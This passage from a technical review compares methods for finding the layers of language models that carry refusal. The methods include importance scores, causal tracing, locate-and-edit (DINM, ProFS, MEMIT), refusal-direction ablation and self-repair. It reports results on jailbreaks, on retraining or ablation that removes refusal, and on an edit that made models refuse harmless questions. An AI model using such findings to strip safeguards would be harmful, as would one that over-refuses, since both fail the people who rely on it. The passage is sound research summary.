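|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | – |
| Weight size | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | – |
| Wanda, summed over each row | 360,083 | 976,078 | 0.9998 |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 0.994 |
| LRP | 830 | 8,320,000 | 0.913 |
| IG | 98 | 1,400,000 | 0.965 |
| Consensus of LRP and IG | 66 | 1,540,000 | 0.945 |

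LRP, IG and their consensus pass this test and the other scores fail, but passing is relative, since even 66 is much worse than 10.6. The most stable scores are among those that fail. Wanda ranks rows almost identically whatever text is used, but removing the rows it ranks lowest still destroys the model. Its higher IoU in the overlap study is therefore not evidence that it finds the right weights. However, Wanda was designed for single weights, and summing its scores over rows and comparing them across the whole network may have made it worse.

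Eswar and colleagues also measured how far the scores agree, using the Jaccard index (another name for IoU). LRP, IG and their consensus each selected 30% of rows, and these selections overlapped by 0.63 to 0.68 on average. But the consensus averages the LRP and IG rankings, so it is bound to agree with both. LRP and IG alone overlapped by 0.49 to 0.55 in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, compared with about 0.18 for random selections.

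The scores that passed ranked early and middle layers as most important, while Wanda and weight size ranked late ones highest. To check whether depth alone explained the results, Eswar and colleagues removed rows at random, but took as many from each layer as LRP or IG had. With LRP's numbers, perplexity was 459, better than the 830 for the rows LRP selected. With IG's numbers, it was 1,301, compared with 98 for the rows IG selected. They emphasise that neither control matches the consensus, but both are far better than removing rows at random from the whole network. For general language ability, then, choosing how many rows to remove from each layer accounts for most of the benefit of LRP and much of that of IG.

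### The same test on refusal

For refusal, Eswar and colleagues looked for rows that push the model towards compliance more on harmful prompts than on matched harmless ones. They ranked the rows within each layer, penalising those that matter for ordinary text. Zeroing the top rows should make the model refuse more often. Most other studies in this area look for components whose removal weakens refusal, so they could find different components even if every method works.

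In Llama-3.1-8B, zeroing the rows selected by LRP, IG or the consensus raised refusal of prompts about hate and crime to between 82% and 95%. Before zeroing, the model refused 49% of the hate prompts. It still answered at least 92% of the matched harmless prompts afterwards, but it refused 57% to 88% of the harder harmless prompts in OR-Bench, up from 30%. Zeroing the rows selected by mean activation failed again, reducing refusal of hate prompts to 12%. This test did not include Wanda.

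The layer-matched control gave a clearer result here than on ordinary text. The table compares LRP's rows with the same number of random rows from each layer.

| Type of harm | Share of rows zeroed | Refusals, LRP rows | Refusals, random rows in the same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
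| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The choice of rows within the right layers evidently matters a great deal, so choosing the layers alone is not enough to produce refusal. The gap between LRP and random selection probably overstates how much the rows matter. LRP avoids rows needed for ordinary text and random selection doesn't, so some of the control models may have failed to refuse because they could no longer write coherent answers. This is most likely for medical and legal prompts, where zeroing 10% of the rows damaged even the LRP versions so badly that their maths scores fell to zero.

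In Llama-3.1-8B, the two MLP matrices that expand the vector contain 77.6% of the top 1% of rows ranked by LRP. The paper therefore describes refusal as concentrated in MLPs, but the concentration is slight, because those matrices contain two thirds of all the rows in the model.

LRP and IG both produced refusal, but their top 1% of rows overlapped by only 3% to 6% in all four models tested. Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal is redundant, meaning that many different sets of rows can produce it. On hate prompts in Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods also favoured different depths. About 9% of LRP's top rows were in the first third of the network and 44% in the last third, compared with 40% and about 23% for IG. In Qwen3-8B, both favoured early layers. Both methods used the same model, prompts and target, so prompt choice can't explain the difference in Llama.

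## Editing studies: does finding the layer help to change it

Zeroing the rows of a weight matrix is a crude edit. Researchers who want a more precise one often use locate-and-edit, in which they find the layer that seems responsible for a behaviour, change its weights, and check whether the behaviour changes. A successful edit doesn't confirm that they found the right layer, though they may take it that way, because the same edit might have worked just as well at another layer.

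### Tracing and editing facts

Locate-and-edit comes from research on how models store facts. To find the layers that carry a fact, researchers use causal tracing, a kind of activation patching. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, illustrate it with a prompt that asks which city the Space Needle is in. The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" lowers this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activation at one token and layer. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

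$$\text{effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

In their own experiments, Hase and colleagues restore the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at once.

Earlier work used average tracing results to decide where to edit. The editing method ROME changes one MLP's output matrix so that the model gives a new answer. In GPT-J, a 28-layer model, it edits layer 6 by default. Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing an individual fact predicts where an edit to that fact will work. They edited each of 652 facts at nine layers, and measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

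Tracing was almost useless for predicting how well an edit would work. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%. At layer 6, edits worked slightly worse on facts with a larger tracing effect (r = −0.13).

The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks. ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures there. ROME changes what the MLP writes at the subject of the sentence, and after the last layer no attention remains to carry that change to the end of the prompt. If almost all edits at the other layers succeed, tracing has little variation left to predict.

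Further experiments partly answer this objection. Hase and colleagues added three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, leaving much more unexplained than before, but tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edited model had to give the right answer despite a noised subject, which is the situation that tracing creates.

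Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing, which shows where a normal run carries information about a fact, does not address where a change in weights would best alter the answer. They write that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Because every layer adds to the same residual stream, an edit at one layer can override what several others added.

These editing experiments used only short factual prompts in two older models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL. The results could be different for refusal, because refusal depends on the meaning of a whole request.

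### A toxic layer at the end of the network

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Detoxifying Large Language Models via Knowledge Editing*, applied locate-and-edit to safety with a method called DINM. They take a jailbreak prompt with one safe and one unsafe answer, and define the toxic layer as the one where the activations for the two answers are furthest apart:

$$\ell_{\text{toxic}} = \arg\max_{\ell}\ \lVert h_\ell^{\text{safe}} - h_\ell^{\text{unsafe}} \rVert_2$$

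They then retrain only the output matrix of that layer's MLP, for ten steps on this single example. The training makes the safe answer more likely and penalises changes in how the model answers an ordinary question. They also end every prompt with an instruction to answer correctly if the request is reasonable.

With layers numbered from 1, the toxic layer in Llama-2-7B-Chat was layer 29 for 1,147 of the 1,350 test prompts and layer 30 or 32 for the others. In Mistral-7B-v0.1 it was always layer 32, the last one. The pruning study of the same Llama model also placed the "toxic layers" at the end of the network.

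Because activations usually grow with depth, this rule would tend to pick late layers even for answers unrelated to harm. The two answers also differ in wording and content. Applying the rule to a French answer and an English one would show how much the result depends on safety.

The edit raised the share of safe answers from 43.5% to 86.7% in Llama and from 47.3% to 96.8% in Mistral, measured on prompts other than the one used for the edit. To check whether the location mattered, Wang and colleagues edited three other layers of Mistral. The last column averages five tests, one of which uses the edited prompt.

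| Change to Mistral-7B | Safe answers to the edited prompt | Safe answers, average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Added instruction only | 60.9% | 71.6% |
| Instruction and edit at layer 1 | 70.6% | 67.9% |
| Instruction and edit at layer 15 | 80.8% | 76.7% |
| Instruction and edit at layer 31 | 75.6% | 77.6% |
| Instruction and edit at layer 32 | 95.4% | 96.6% |

They conclude that edits work better the closer they are to the toxic layer. The averages rise in that order, but moving the edit from layer 15 to layer 31 gains less than one point, while moving it from 31 to 32 gains 19. On the edited prompt, layer 15 did better than layer 31. So the last layer stands out, but there is little sign of gradual improvement towards it.

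The added instruction also accounts for much of the result. Editing layer 1 gave a lower average than the instruction alone, and editing layers 15 and 31 added only five or six points. The paper also reports a large drop for Mistral from editing a random layer instead of the located one. The scores are identical to those for layer 1, so this seems to be the same experiment and not further evidence. In Llama, editing a random layer gave 80.3% safe answers, compared with 88.6% for the located layer.

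An edit at the last layer may also succeed partly because it is close to the output. No later layer can compensate for it, and it can directly make the words of a refusal more likely. The side effects fit this explanation. The edited models tended to repeat the same warning over and over, and sometimes declined harmless questions, such as which city hosts the International Criminal Court.

Wang and colleagues suggest that DINM partly erases the toxic region, whereas ordinary safety training steers activations around it. A probe trained to measure toxicity in the edited weights showed a reduction of only 2.72%, while safe answers rose by about 50 points, so erasure is probably not the main reason for the rise.

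### Early and late layers in GPT-2

Two studies of GPT-2 models link toxic text to layers at opposite ends of the network. These models have little or no trained refusal behaviour, so the studies measure how often a model continues a prompt with offensive language.

In *On Localizing and Deleting Toxic Memories in Large Language Models*, Das, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used about 1,300 innocuous-looking prompts that GPT2-XL tends to continue offensively. For causal tracing, they added noise to the phrase in each prompt that a classifier rated most toxic. The largest effects were usually in the MLPs of the first six of 48 layers. They then used MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-style edit over several layers, to make the model respond with a stock sentence declining to engage.

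| Layers edited in GPT2-XL | Toxic continuations | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 78.2 |
| One traced layer | 56.2% | 88.6 |
| One random layer (average of five runs) | 47.5% | 88.1 |
| Several traced layers | 53.4% | 105.6 |
| Several random layers among the first 15 | 37.4% | 133.0 |
| Several random layers from the whole network | 28.6% | 106.1 |

Editing random layers reduced toxicity more than editing the traced ones, as Hase and colleagues might have predicted. Das and colleagues warn that random edits reduce toxicity at the expense of fluency, but in the table, editing random layers from the whole network gives almost the same perplexity as editing the traced layers. With a different target response, random edits raised perplexity more than traced edits (129, compared with 98.9), and some of the resulting text was degenerate. Degenerate text is rarely toxic, so damage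 to the model may explain part of the apparent success of random edits.

The randomly chosen layers are also mostly later ones, because 42 of the 48 layers are outside the traced region. Das and colleagues don't report the same averaging over runs for groups of layers as they do for single layers, so the 28.6% may depend on a lucky choice of layers.

Tracing was more useful for deleting the toxic continuation than for replacing it. On about 100 prompts, deletion in the traced layers left 22.3% of continuations toxic, with a perplexity of 102.4. Deletion in random early layers left 19.4% toxic, but perplexity rose to 125.9 and the text was slightly less coherent. Editing the traced layers therefore seems to harm text quality less, though it also removes less toxicity.

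Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, edited the weights without any further training. Their method, ProFS, subtracts the activations for non-toxic sentences from those for matched toxic ones and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions $v_1, \dots, v_k$ of the difference at each layer. It then removes those directions from what the layer's MLP can write:

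$$W' = \Big(I - \sum_{i=1}^{k} v_i v_i^{\top}\Big) W$$

This resembles directional ablation built into the weights, but it uses several directions per layer. Uppaal and colleagues chose to edit the later layers because earlier research suggested that those layers handle meaning, while the first layers handle surface features. They then tested this choice on GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers.

| Layers edited in GPT-2 medium | Toxicity | Perplexity |
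|---|---|---|
| None | 48.0% | 29.7 |
| 1–10 | 74.6% | 38.4 |
| 5–15 | 44.8% | 30.1 |
| 10–20 | 32.0% | 30.4 |
| 15–24 | 26.8% | 32.5 |
| 1–24 | 49.8% | 46.3 |

Editing the first ten layers made the model more toxic, and editing all of them cancelled the benefit of the late edits. This is fairly strong evidence that this edit works better in the later half of the model, though toxicity may not begin there. When Uppaal and colleagues converted the main directions into words, the first two gave mostly swear words. Removing those directions in late layers blocks such words just before the model would write them.

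That might reconcile the two studies. Causal tracing may have found the layers where GPT2-XL processes a provocative phrase, while ProFS changes the layers that determine which words a related model produces. The first six layers could matter for processing the prompt and still be a poor place to change the response.

Uppaal and colleagues also edited layers 11 to 24 one at a time and found that the changes in word probabilities nearly added up to the change from editing those layers together. The same was true when they copied layers from a version trained with direct preference optimisation into the original model. Zong and colleagues, by contrast, describe safety alignment as "interaction-sensitive". The two findings may be compatible, because the number of refusals can jump even when the underlying effects add up.

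### Layers that favour "Sure"

Jailbroken models often begin a harmful answer with a word such as "Sure". Ouyang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Level Self-Exposure and Patch*, look for the layers that favour such words. Their method, Layer-AdvPatcher, reads word probabilities $P_l$ from each layer $l$ in the same way as the pruning study's toxic score. It then adds up the probabilities of a set $T$ of affirmative words and averages over $N$ harmful prompts $x_j$:

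$$S(l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ \sum_{t \in T} P_l(t \mid x_j)$$

The score peaks at layer 28 in Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and at layers 21 to 24 in Llama-2-7B-Chat, counting from 0. Ouyang and colleagues say they edit the highest-scoring layer and its neighbours, but they edit layers 29 and 30 in Mistral and layers 30 and 31 in Llama. A switch to counting from 1 might explain the difference in Mistral, but not in Llama, where the edit is at least six layers above the peak.

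The edit trains these layers to make harmful answers less likely, and its results are mixed. When Mistral was attacked with GCG, an automated method for finding jailbreak prompts, the average harmfulness score a judge model gave its answers fell from 3.88 to 3.22, but the share of successful attacks rose from 41.4% to 58.7%. In Llama, the success rate fell slightly for two kinds of jailbreak but rose from 62% to 70% for a third. The tests of other locations cover only layers 27 to 30, so they don't show whether editing an early or middle layer would have worked better.

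### Why the safety results conflict

The four safety studies differ in almost every part of their design, so their layer numbers don't amount to a direct disagreement about refusal.

| Method | Models and behaviour | Basis for choosing layers | Main layers edited | Comparison layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINM | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-v0.1; unsafe answers to jailbreaks | Distance between safe and unsafe answers | 29–32 of 32 | Three single layers in Mistral, a random layer in Llama |
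| Tracing with MEMIT | GPT2-XL; toxic continuations | Causal tracing | Within the first 6 of 48 | Random single layers and groups |
| ProFS | GPT-2 medium and four larger models; toxic continuations | Earlier research on late layers | 15–24 of 24 in GPT-2 medium | Four other ranges in GPT-2 medium |
| Layer-AdvPatcher | Llama-2-7B-Chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3; jailbreaks | Probability of affirmative words | The last few of 32 | Only other late layers |

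GPT-2 dates from 2019, and Llama 2 and the first Mistral model from 2023, so these results are now mostly of historical interest. The same layers may not be the best ones to edit in a current chat model. Only the MEMIT and ProFS studies, which make broad comparisons, test location with any thoroughness, and neither measures trained refusal.

### Tests from 2026

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested refusal in six chat models from 2024, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B. They took copies that had stopped refusing after harmful retraining and patched in the original model's activations, one layer at a time. Refusal returned abruptly at a fairly consistent depth in each model. With all the weights up to that depth fixed, retraining the later layers on 100 harmful examples still brought refusal close to zero in all six models, so that depth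 is not the only place where weight changes can remove refusal.

The patching result can still be correct. It shows that the later layers can turn the original activations into a refusal even after retraining, but not that they would keep doing so if someone changed them further. Lee and colleagues compare their finding with Hase and colleagues' finding about facts.

Tracing did help in *Where Identity Lives*, a 2026 study of removing knowledge about people from models that process images. Updating only the MLP layers with the largest tracing effects made the model forget a good deal while keeping most of its other knowledge, and no other layers tested did both. Updating middle-ranked MLPs made the model forget too little, while updating random or low-ranked layers made it forget only by losing other knowledge as well. Attention also had a strong tracing peak, yet updating it removed hardly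 anything. Tracing was therefore useful for choosing among MLPs but would have been misleading for choosing between MLPs and attention.

*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026), which is also about removing knowledge, treats location as one factor in deciding where to edit. Some safety work relies on location more directly. *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) edits weights linked to selected safety neurons, and the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that this made jailbreaks less successful in Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the editing paper also replaces its safety neurons with ones selected by a probe. This compares two ways of locating neurons, but only a comparison with random neurons would show whether locating them helps at all.

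### What a successful edit can show

Comparisons with random locations can mislead too, if the edit suits some locations better than others. Wang and Veitch (2025) showed this for truthfulness in Alpaca-7B in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They used probes to select 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads and added a "truthful" direction to the output of each. This worked much better than doing the same to 16 random heads, a result that would normally count as good evidence that the selected heads were special.

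Wang and Veitch then replaced the fixed direction with an edit optimised for whichever heads they were testing. The random heads now often did as well as the selected ones, and nearly as well as training all the heads. When they edited 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time, five matched the full training, and none of those five had stood out in the probe results. They conclude that a successful edit on its own provides little or no evidence that a location encodes the behaviour.

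The same problem could affect DINM's comparison of layers. A learning rate that suits layer 32 may be too low or too high for layer 15. A fair test would tune the edit separately for each layer and compare edits that degrade harmless answers equally. If layer 32 still worked best, researchers could use the same procedure to make the model answer in French. If layer 32 were the best place for that too, its advantage would probably come from being next to the output.

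An edit is better evidence that a layer carries safety behaviour when researchers name the layer in advance and well-tuned edits of the same size fail at other layers. Without such comparisons, a successful edit shows only that changing the layer can change the behaviour.

Location may still affect how long an edit lasts. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo models on the personal details of invented people, divided into groups. Training on each group could change only that group's own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, so the researchers knew where the information was. They then tried to remove some of the details with existing methods, and with an "oracle" that edited only the correct weights.

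In the 1-billion-parameter model, the best existing method removed email addresses almost as well as the oracle. But its changes barely distinguished the correct weights from the others (AUROC 0.515, compared with 0.915 for the oracle and 0.5 for chance). When Boglioni and colleagues later trained the edited models on other people's details, fewer of the deleted email addresses came back in the model edited with the oracle. For numerical details such as phone numbers, the two methods were equally resistant to this training.

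The chosen weights were scattered across nearly all the layers, so this experiment can't show whether a layer is the right unit to look for. But researchers could adapt it to refusal by training a base model to refuse while changing only a few known layers. They could then check whether tracing, importance scores and edits find those layers.

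## The answers side by side, and why they differ

Researchers have no model whose refusal layers they already know, so they can only compare the methods with one another. Meta's Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters are best for this comparison because researchers have applied most of the methods to at least one of them. These models all have 32 layers. The table counts layers from 0 and gives relative depth as the layer number divided by 32.

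| Model | Method | Layers | Relative depth | Sense of "carries" | Prompts and scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Ablating one attention head, Zhou and colleagues | 2 | 0.06 | Necessary | Harmful requests; change in output probabilities |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Removing layers, Zhao and colleagues | 4–6 | 0.13–0.19 | Necessary | Plain harmful requests; GPT-4 as judge |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Silencing safety neurons | 0–9 | 0–0.28 | Necessary | Harmful requests; keywords |
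| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Angles and rescaling, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* | 6–14 | 0.19–0.44 | Readable, then editable | Harmful and harmless questions; refusals of alarming but harmless ones |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues | 14 | 0.44 | Source of a direction that works | Plain requests; log-odds of the first refusal token |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Toxic layers by affirmative words, Ouyang and colleagues | 21–24 | 0.66–0.75 | Readable | Harmful prompts; probability of words such as "Sure" |
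| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Toxic layer by distance between answers, DINM | 28 | 0.88 | Readable | Jailbreaks; distance between activations |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Toxic layers by token score, Zhao and colleagues | 29–31 | 0.91–0.97 | Readable | Jailbreaks; score of the token the model produced |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Angles and rescaling, *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* | 6–12 | 0.19–0.38 | Readable, then editable | As for Llama-2 |
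| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues | 12 | 0.38 | Source of a direction that works | As for Llama-2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Silencing safety neurons | 0–15 | 0–0.47 | Necessary | As for Llama-2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Ablating a direction at one layer, 2026 replication | 12 | 0.38 | Necessary | Harmful requests; refusal score |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Importance scores, Eswar and colleagues | LRP favours the last third, IG the first | – | Editable | Hate prompts; refusal classifier |
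| Llama-3.1-8B | Ablating a harm direction, Mohammad and Bayazıt | 13–17 | 0.41–0.53 | Partly necessary | Jailbreaks; Llama-Guard-3 as judge |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other safety training | Transplanting MLPs, Zong and colleagues | 8–11 | 0.25–0.34 | Sufficient in the base model | Requests that only the aligned model refuses; read by hand |
| Llama-3.1-8B, other safety training | Patching, *Beyond Shallow Alignment* | 29–31 | 0.91–0.97 | Roughly necessary | Matched pairs; logit difference |

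Mohammad and Bayazıt number layers from 1, as does DINM, so their layer numbers are one lower here than in print. The bands from *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* are given as published. If that paper also numbers layers from 1, its bands should be one lower too.

The results from steering, rescaling and transplantation overlap between about a quarter and two fifths of the way through the network. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) found that steering the Llama-2 chat models had its largest effect about two fifths of the way through. The best layers for steering towards and away from refusal were two layers apart in the 7B model and the same in the 70B model.

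The results pointing to layers 8 to 11 and to layer 12 are closer than they look, because Arditi and colleagues read the residual stream at the start of a layer. A direction from layer 12 therefore comes from the first point where layers 8 to 11 have all added their output. But the transplantation result is the weakest of the three, since layers 8 to 11 alone hardly made the Llama base model refuse. Zong and colleagues also transplanted five neighbouring layers at a time, including their attention weights, into the Qwen base model. In the larger check, the first, middle and last five layers each gave 8 refusals out of 100, so depth made no visible difference.

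Removing layers points to an earlier part of the network, and the toxic-layer methods and patching point to its end.

### How much overlap chance would give

Wide bands often overlap by accident. Suppose one band covers $a$ layers somewhere in the middle of a network with $L$ layers, and a second band of $b$ layers falls at random. The second band has $L-b+1$ possible positions and touches the first in $a+b-1$ of them, so the probability of any overlap is

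$$P = \frac{a+b-1}{L-b+1}$$

Two bands of ten layers in a 32-layer model would overlap by chance 19 times out of 23, or 83% of the time. In Llama-2-7B, the nine layers found by rescaling and the three found by pruning share layer 6. They would share at least one layer by chance 37% of the time (11/30). Transplantation has only eight possible blocks, three of which overlap with layers 6 to 12.

A more demanding comparison uses models that two studies share. Both Arditi and colleagues and *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models* studied Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2B. The refusal directions came from layers 14, 12 and 10, and the published bands are 6–14, 6–12 and 6–11, so all three directions fall inside. The selection rule for directions allows 26 layers in each Llama model and 15 in Gemma. A random choice would therefore land inside all three bands with a probability of

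$$\frac{9}{26} \times \frac{7}{26} \times \frac{6}{15} \approx 0.037$$

If useful directions can't come from the first five layers of the Llama models or the first three of Gemma, the probability rises to about 0.07, which is modest evidence of real agreement. In both Llama models, though, the direction sits exactly on the upper edge of the band, the part of the result that Li and colleagues could not reproduce.

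Both methods also contrast harmful with harmless prompts at tokens after the request, so a good direction is likely to appear at about the depth where the angles begin to differ. Researchers' default settings also push results towards the middle layers. Arditi and colleagues exclude the last fifth of the network, and the unconditional steering method that Canesse and colleagues tested acts only on the middle half.

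Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they don't share a bias. The three toxic-layer methods in the table agree fairly well that the important layers are late, but each would probably favour late layers for almost any behaviour. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) found a similar problem with importance scores in GPT-2 Small, on the task of judging whether film reviews are positive. For one classifier, three scoring methods ranked internal features similarly, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But the scores correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the measured effects of changing the features, and did not predict the direction of those effects.

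### Two layers and a threshold

Different tests can give opposite answers even when every measurement is perfect. For example, layers A and B of an aligned model might each add 2 units of refusal to the residual stream on harmful prompts and none on harmless ones. Neither layer adds any in the base model. The aligned model refuses when the total refusal in the stream exceeds a threshold.

| Test | Threshold 1.5 | Threshold 3 |
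|---|---|---|
| Remove A or B from the aligned model | Total 2: still refuses | Total 2: stops refusing |
| Transplant A or B into the base model | Total 2: refuses | Total 2: does not refuse |
| Probe the stream after A, then after B | 2 against 0, then 4 against 0 | 2 against 0, then 4 against 0 |

With a threshold of 1.5, either layer is sufficient and neither is necessary. A researcher who ablates single layers would conclude that refusal is in neither layer, while one who transplants single layers would find it in both. With a threshold of 3, both layers are necessary and neither is sufficient, so each researcher would reach the opposite conclusion. A researcher using a probe would get the same result at both thresholds, and would also find the signal in every layer between A and B, although those layers add nothing to it.

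Ablating the refusal direction at every layer brings the total to 0, which ends refusal under either threshold, so we can't use that experiment to tell the two cases apart.

Whether two layers are redundant or both necessary can depend on the prompt. Suppose the threshold for refusal is 1.5 and a jailbreak halves what each layer adds, from 2 to 1. On a plain request, removing either layer leaves 2, so the model still refuses. On a jailbreak, the two layers together add 2, which is enough for refusal, but removing either one leaves only 1 and ends refusal. A study that tests only one kind of prompt would miss this difference.

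Measuring the total instead of counting refusals removes much of the confusion. For plain requests, removing A lowers the total from 4 to 2 whatever the threshold is. Log-odds are closer to a measure of the total than refusal counts are, but the log-odds of the first token may not be proportional to anything inside the model.

In real models, too, a signal that a probe can read does not necessarily control the answer. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* tried to restore refusal on harmful requests that a multilingual model had answered, by adding a harm direction at every step of generation. This worked in 93% of cases at layer 8, 47% at layer 12 and 29% at layer 14. A random direction of the same length restored refusal in about 13% of cases in a test at layer 10. A refusal direction taken from the output position cleanly separated refusals from compliant answers, but steering with it restored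 refusal in at most one of five cases. The difference is large, although five cases are very few.

Separation can be even weaker evidence than this. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) points out that a probe with few prompts and many dimensions can perfectly separate almost any two topics in its training data. With 200 prompts and the 4,096 dimensions of a Llama 8B model, a probe could usually fit random labels too. A probe is informative only if it works on new prompts and does better than probes trained on irrelevant contrasts.

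### Layers that make up for one another

In the example, layer B adds the same amount whether or not A is present. In a real model, removing A changes B's input, and B may then add more. If B's contribution rose from 2 to 3, removing A would lower the total by only 1, and A would look half as important as it is. Researchers call this self-repair, or the Hydra effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads in models of several families and sizes, using ordinary text. Later components partly restored the lost effect, but the amount varied greatly between prompts and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect. Some of the repair came from the final normalisation, which rescales the remaining contributions when one is removed, and some came from small groups of neurons.

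Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that many of these neurons are active all along, rather than switching on only when others are disabled. They asked four chat models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whether statements were true or false. In the Llama model, a single neuron in layer 18 accounted for 52.7% of the preference for the right answer, while some later neurons pushed the other way. When the researchers weakened the signal from layer 18, those later neurons pushed less too, so the answer changed less than expected.

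They describe a later neuron's contribution as a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the researcher removes the true-or-false signal, and −1 when the researcher replaces it with the signal from the opposite statement. "Own" is what the neuron contributes without that signal. If own is 1 and $\gamma$ is −1.5, the neuron contributes −0.5 normally, 1 after removal and 2.5 after the swap. The apparent repair is twice as large after the swap (3) as after removal (1.5), although the neuron follows the same rule in both cases. Two ablation studies of the same layer could therefore disagree only because one removes the signal and the other swaps it.

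Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these opposed the signal. The components were chosen because their weights write words about truth or falsity, so the proportions may be different elsewhere.

Evidence about self-repair in refusal is thinner. The most direct evidence comes from *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*, where switching off early features made previously inactive features in later layers contribute to refusal. These later features seem more like a backup than a constant opposing force. But a sparse autoencoder keeps many features at exactly zero until their input passes a threshold, so a gradual change in the model could look sudden.

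*Beyond Shallow Alignment* uses the Hydra effect to explain why steering one attention head in a Gemma model hardly reduced harmful answers, but it doesn't measure whether other heads compensated. The steered head, one of many similar ones, may instead have been too weak. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), a study of attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, also lists self-repair as a limitation of ablation without measuring it.

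Self-repair probably makes early layers look less important than they are, because more layers remain to compensate for them. Damage from the intervention has the opposite effect. Nobody knows which bias is larger for refusal, so correcting for only one could make the ranking of layers less accurate.

### Strength and damage

Comparing layers at one fixed steering strength could mislead, because very strong steering at any layer produces refusal nearly all the time, which can hide differences between layers. Joad and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared eleven refusal-related directions. The directions behaved almost identically at high strength, but at moderate strength, those for safety and content policy raised refusal faster than those for requests that were beyond the model's abilities or missing details.

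Strong steering can also break the model. In the Llama model that *Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained by supervised fine-tuning, accuracy on 200 general knowledge questions fell from 35.5% to 16.5% at a steering strength of 5 and to 0% at a strength of 10. Guessing on these four-option questions should give about 25%, so the steered model often failed to produce a usable answer. Counting refusals at such strengths would show very little about where refusal is located.

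Comparing an ablation with a disturbance of the same size can separate the effect of losing a block's content from the effect of general damage. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) made this comparison in a vision model, using disturbances that matched each ablation in size and position but were unrelated to what the block had computed. It found that compensation by other blocks depended on the content of the removed block, not just on the size of the change. None of the layer-removal results in the Llama table has a control like this.

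### Prompts, scoring and training

A system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) can change the result of an intervention more than the choice of layer does. After Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from the weights of Llama-2-7B, the model gave harmful answers to 22.6% of test requests with its default system prompt and 79.9% without it. For Qwen 7B, the figures were 79.2% and 74.8%. When they tried twelve different system prompts, Llama-2 averaged 30.0% with a standard deviation of 23.3 points, and Qwen averaged 76.7% with a standard deviation of 5.9 points.

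Two groups could apply the same change to Llama-2-7B and disagree about whether it matters if only one of them uses the system prompt. The prompt may add a second source of refusal that the direction doesn't cover, or it may strengthen the refusal signal that remains. Either would change how close the model is to its threshold for refusing, and so could change which layers look necessary.

The kind of request can more directly change which layers are involved in refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* found that, in Gemma-2-9B, the component for self-referential prompts takes effect in earlier layers than the one for harmful content, though it acknowledges that both could feed a shared mechanism that produces the refusal. A study that mixes the two kinds of prompt might report a range of layers that doesn't match either kind.

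How responses are scored seems more likely to change the size of an effect than which layers show it, except in late layers, where an intervention can change the wording of a refusal.

The effect of training is harder to separate from the other factors, because the name "Llama-3.1-8B" covers several differently trained models. The replication used Meta's chat model, Zong and colleagues used another group's fine-tuned version of that model, and *Beyond Shallow Alignment* trained three versions of its own. In two of the three, the refusal direction was longest relative to the activations at layers 22 to 27, well after layer 12. In the third, which was trained on written reasoning, its relative length grew gradually with depth, without a sharp peak.

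The refusal directions of the three versions also moved away from the base model's and from one another. The two versions trained without reasoning stayed closest to each other, as they did in Gemma and Qwen. This is fairly good evidence that the training method changes how the model represents refusal. The evidence that it changes which layers are responsible for refusal is much weaker, because the search for important components covered only late layers.

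### Which disagreements are real

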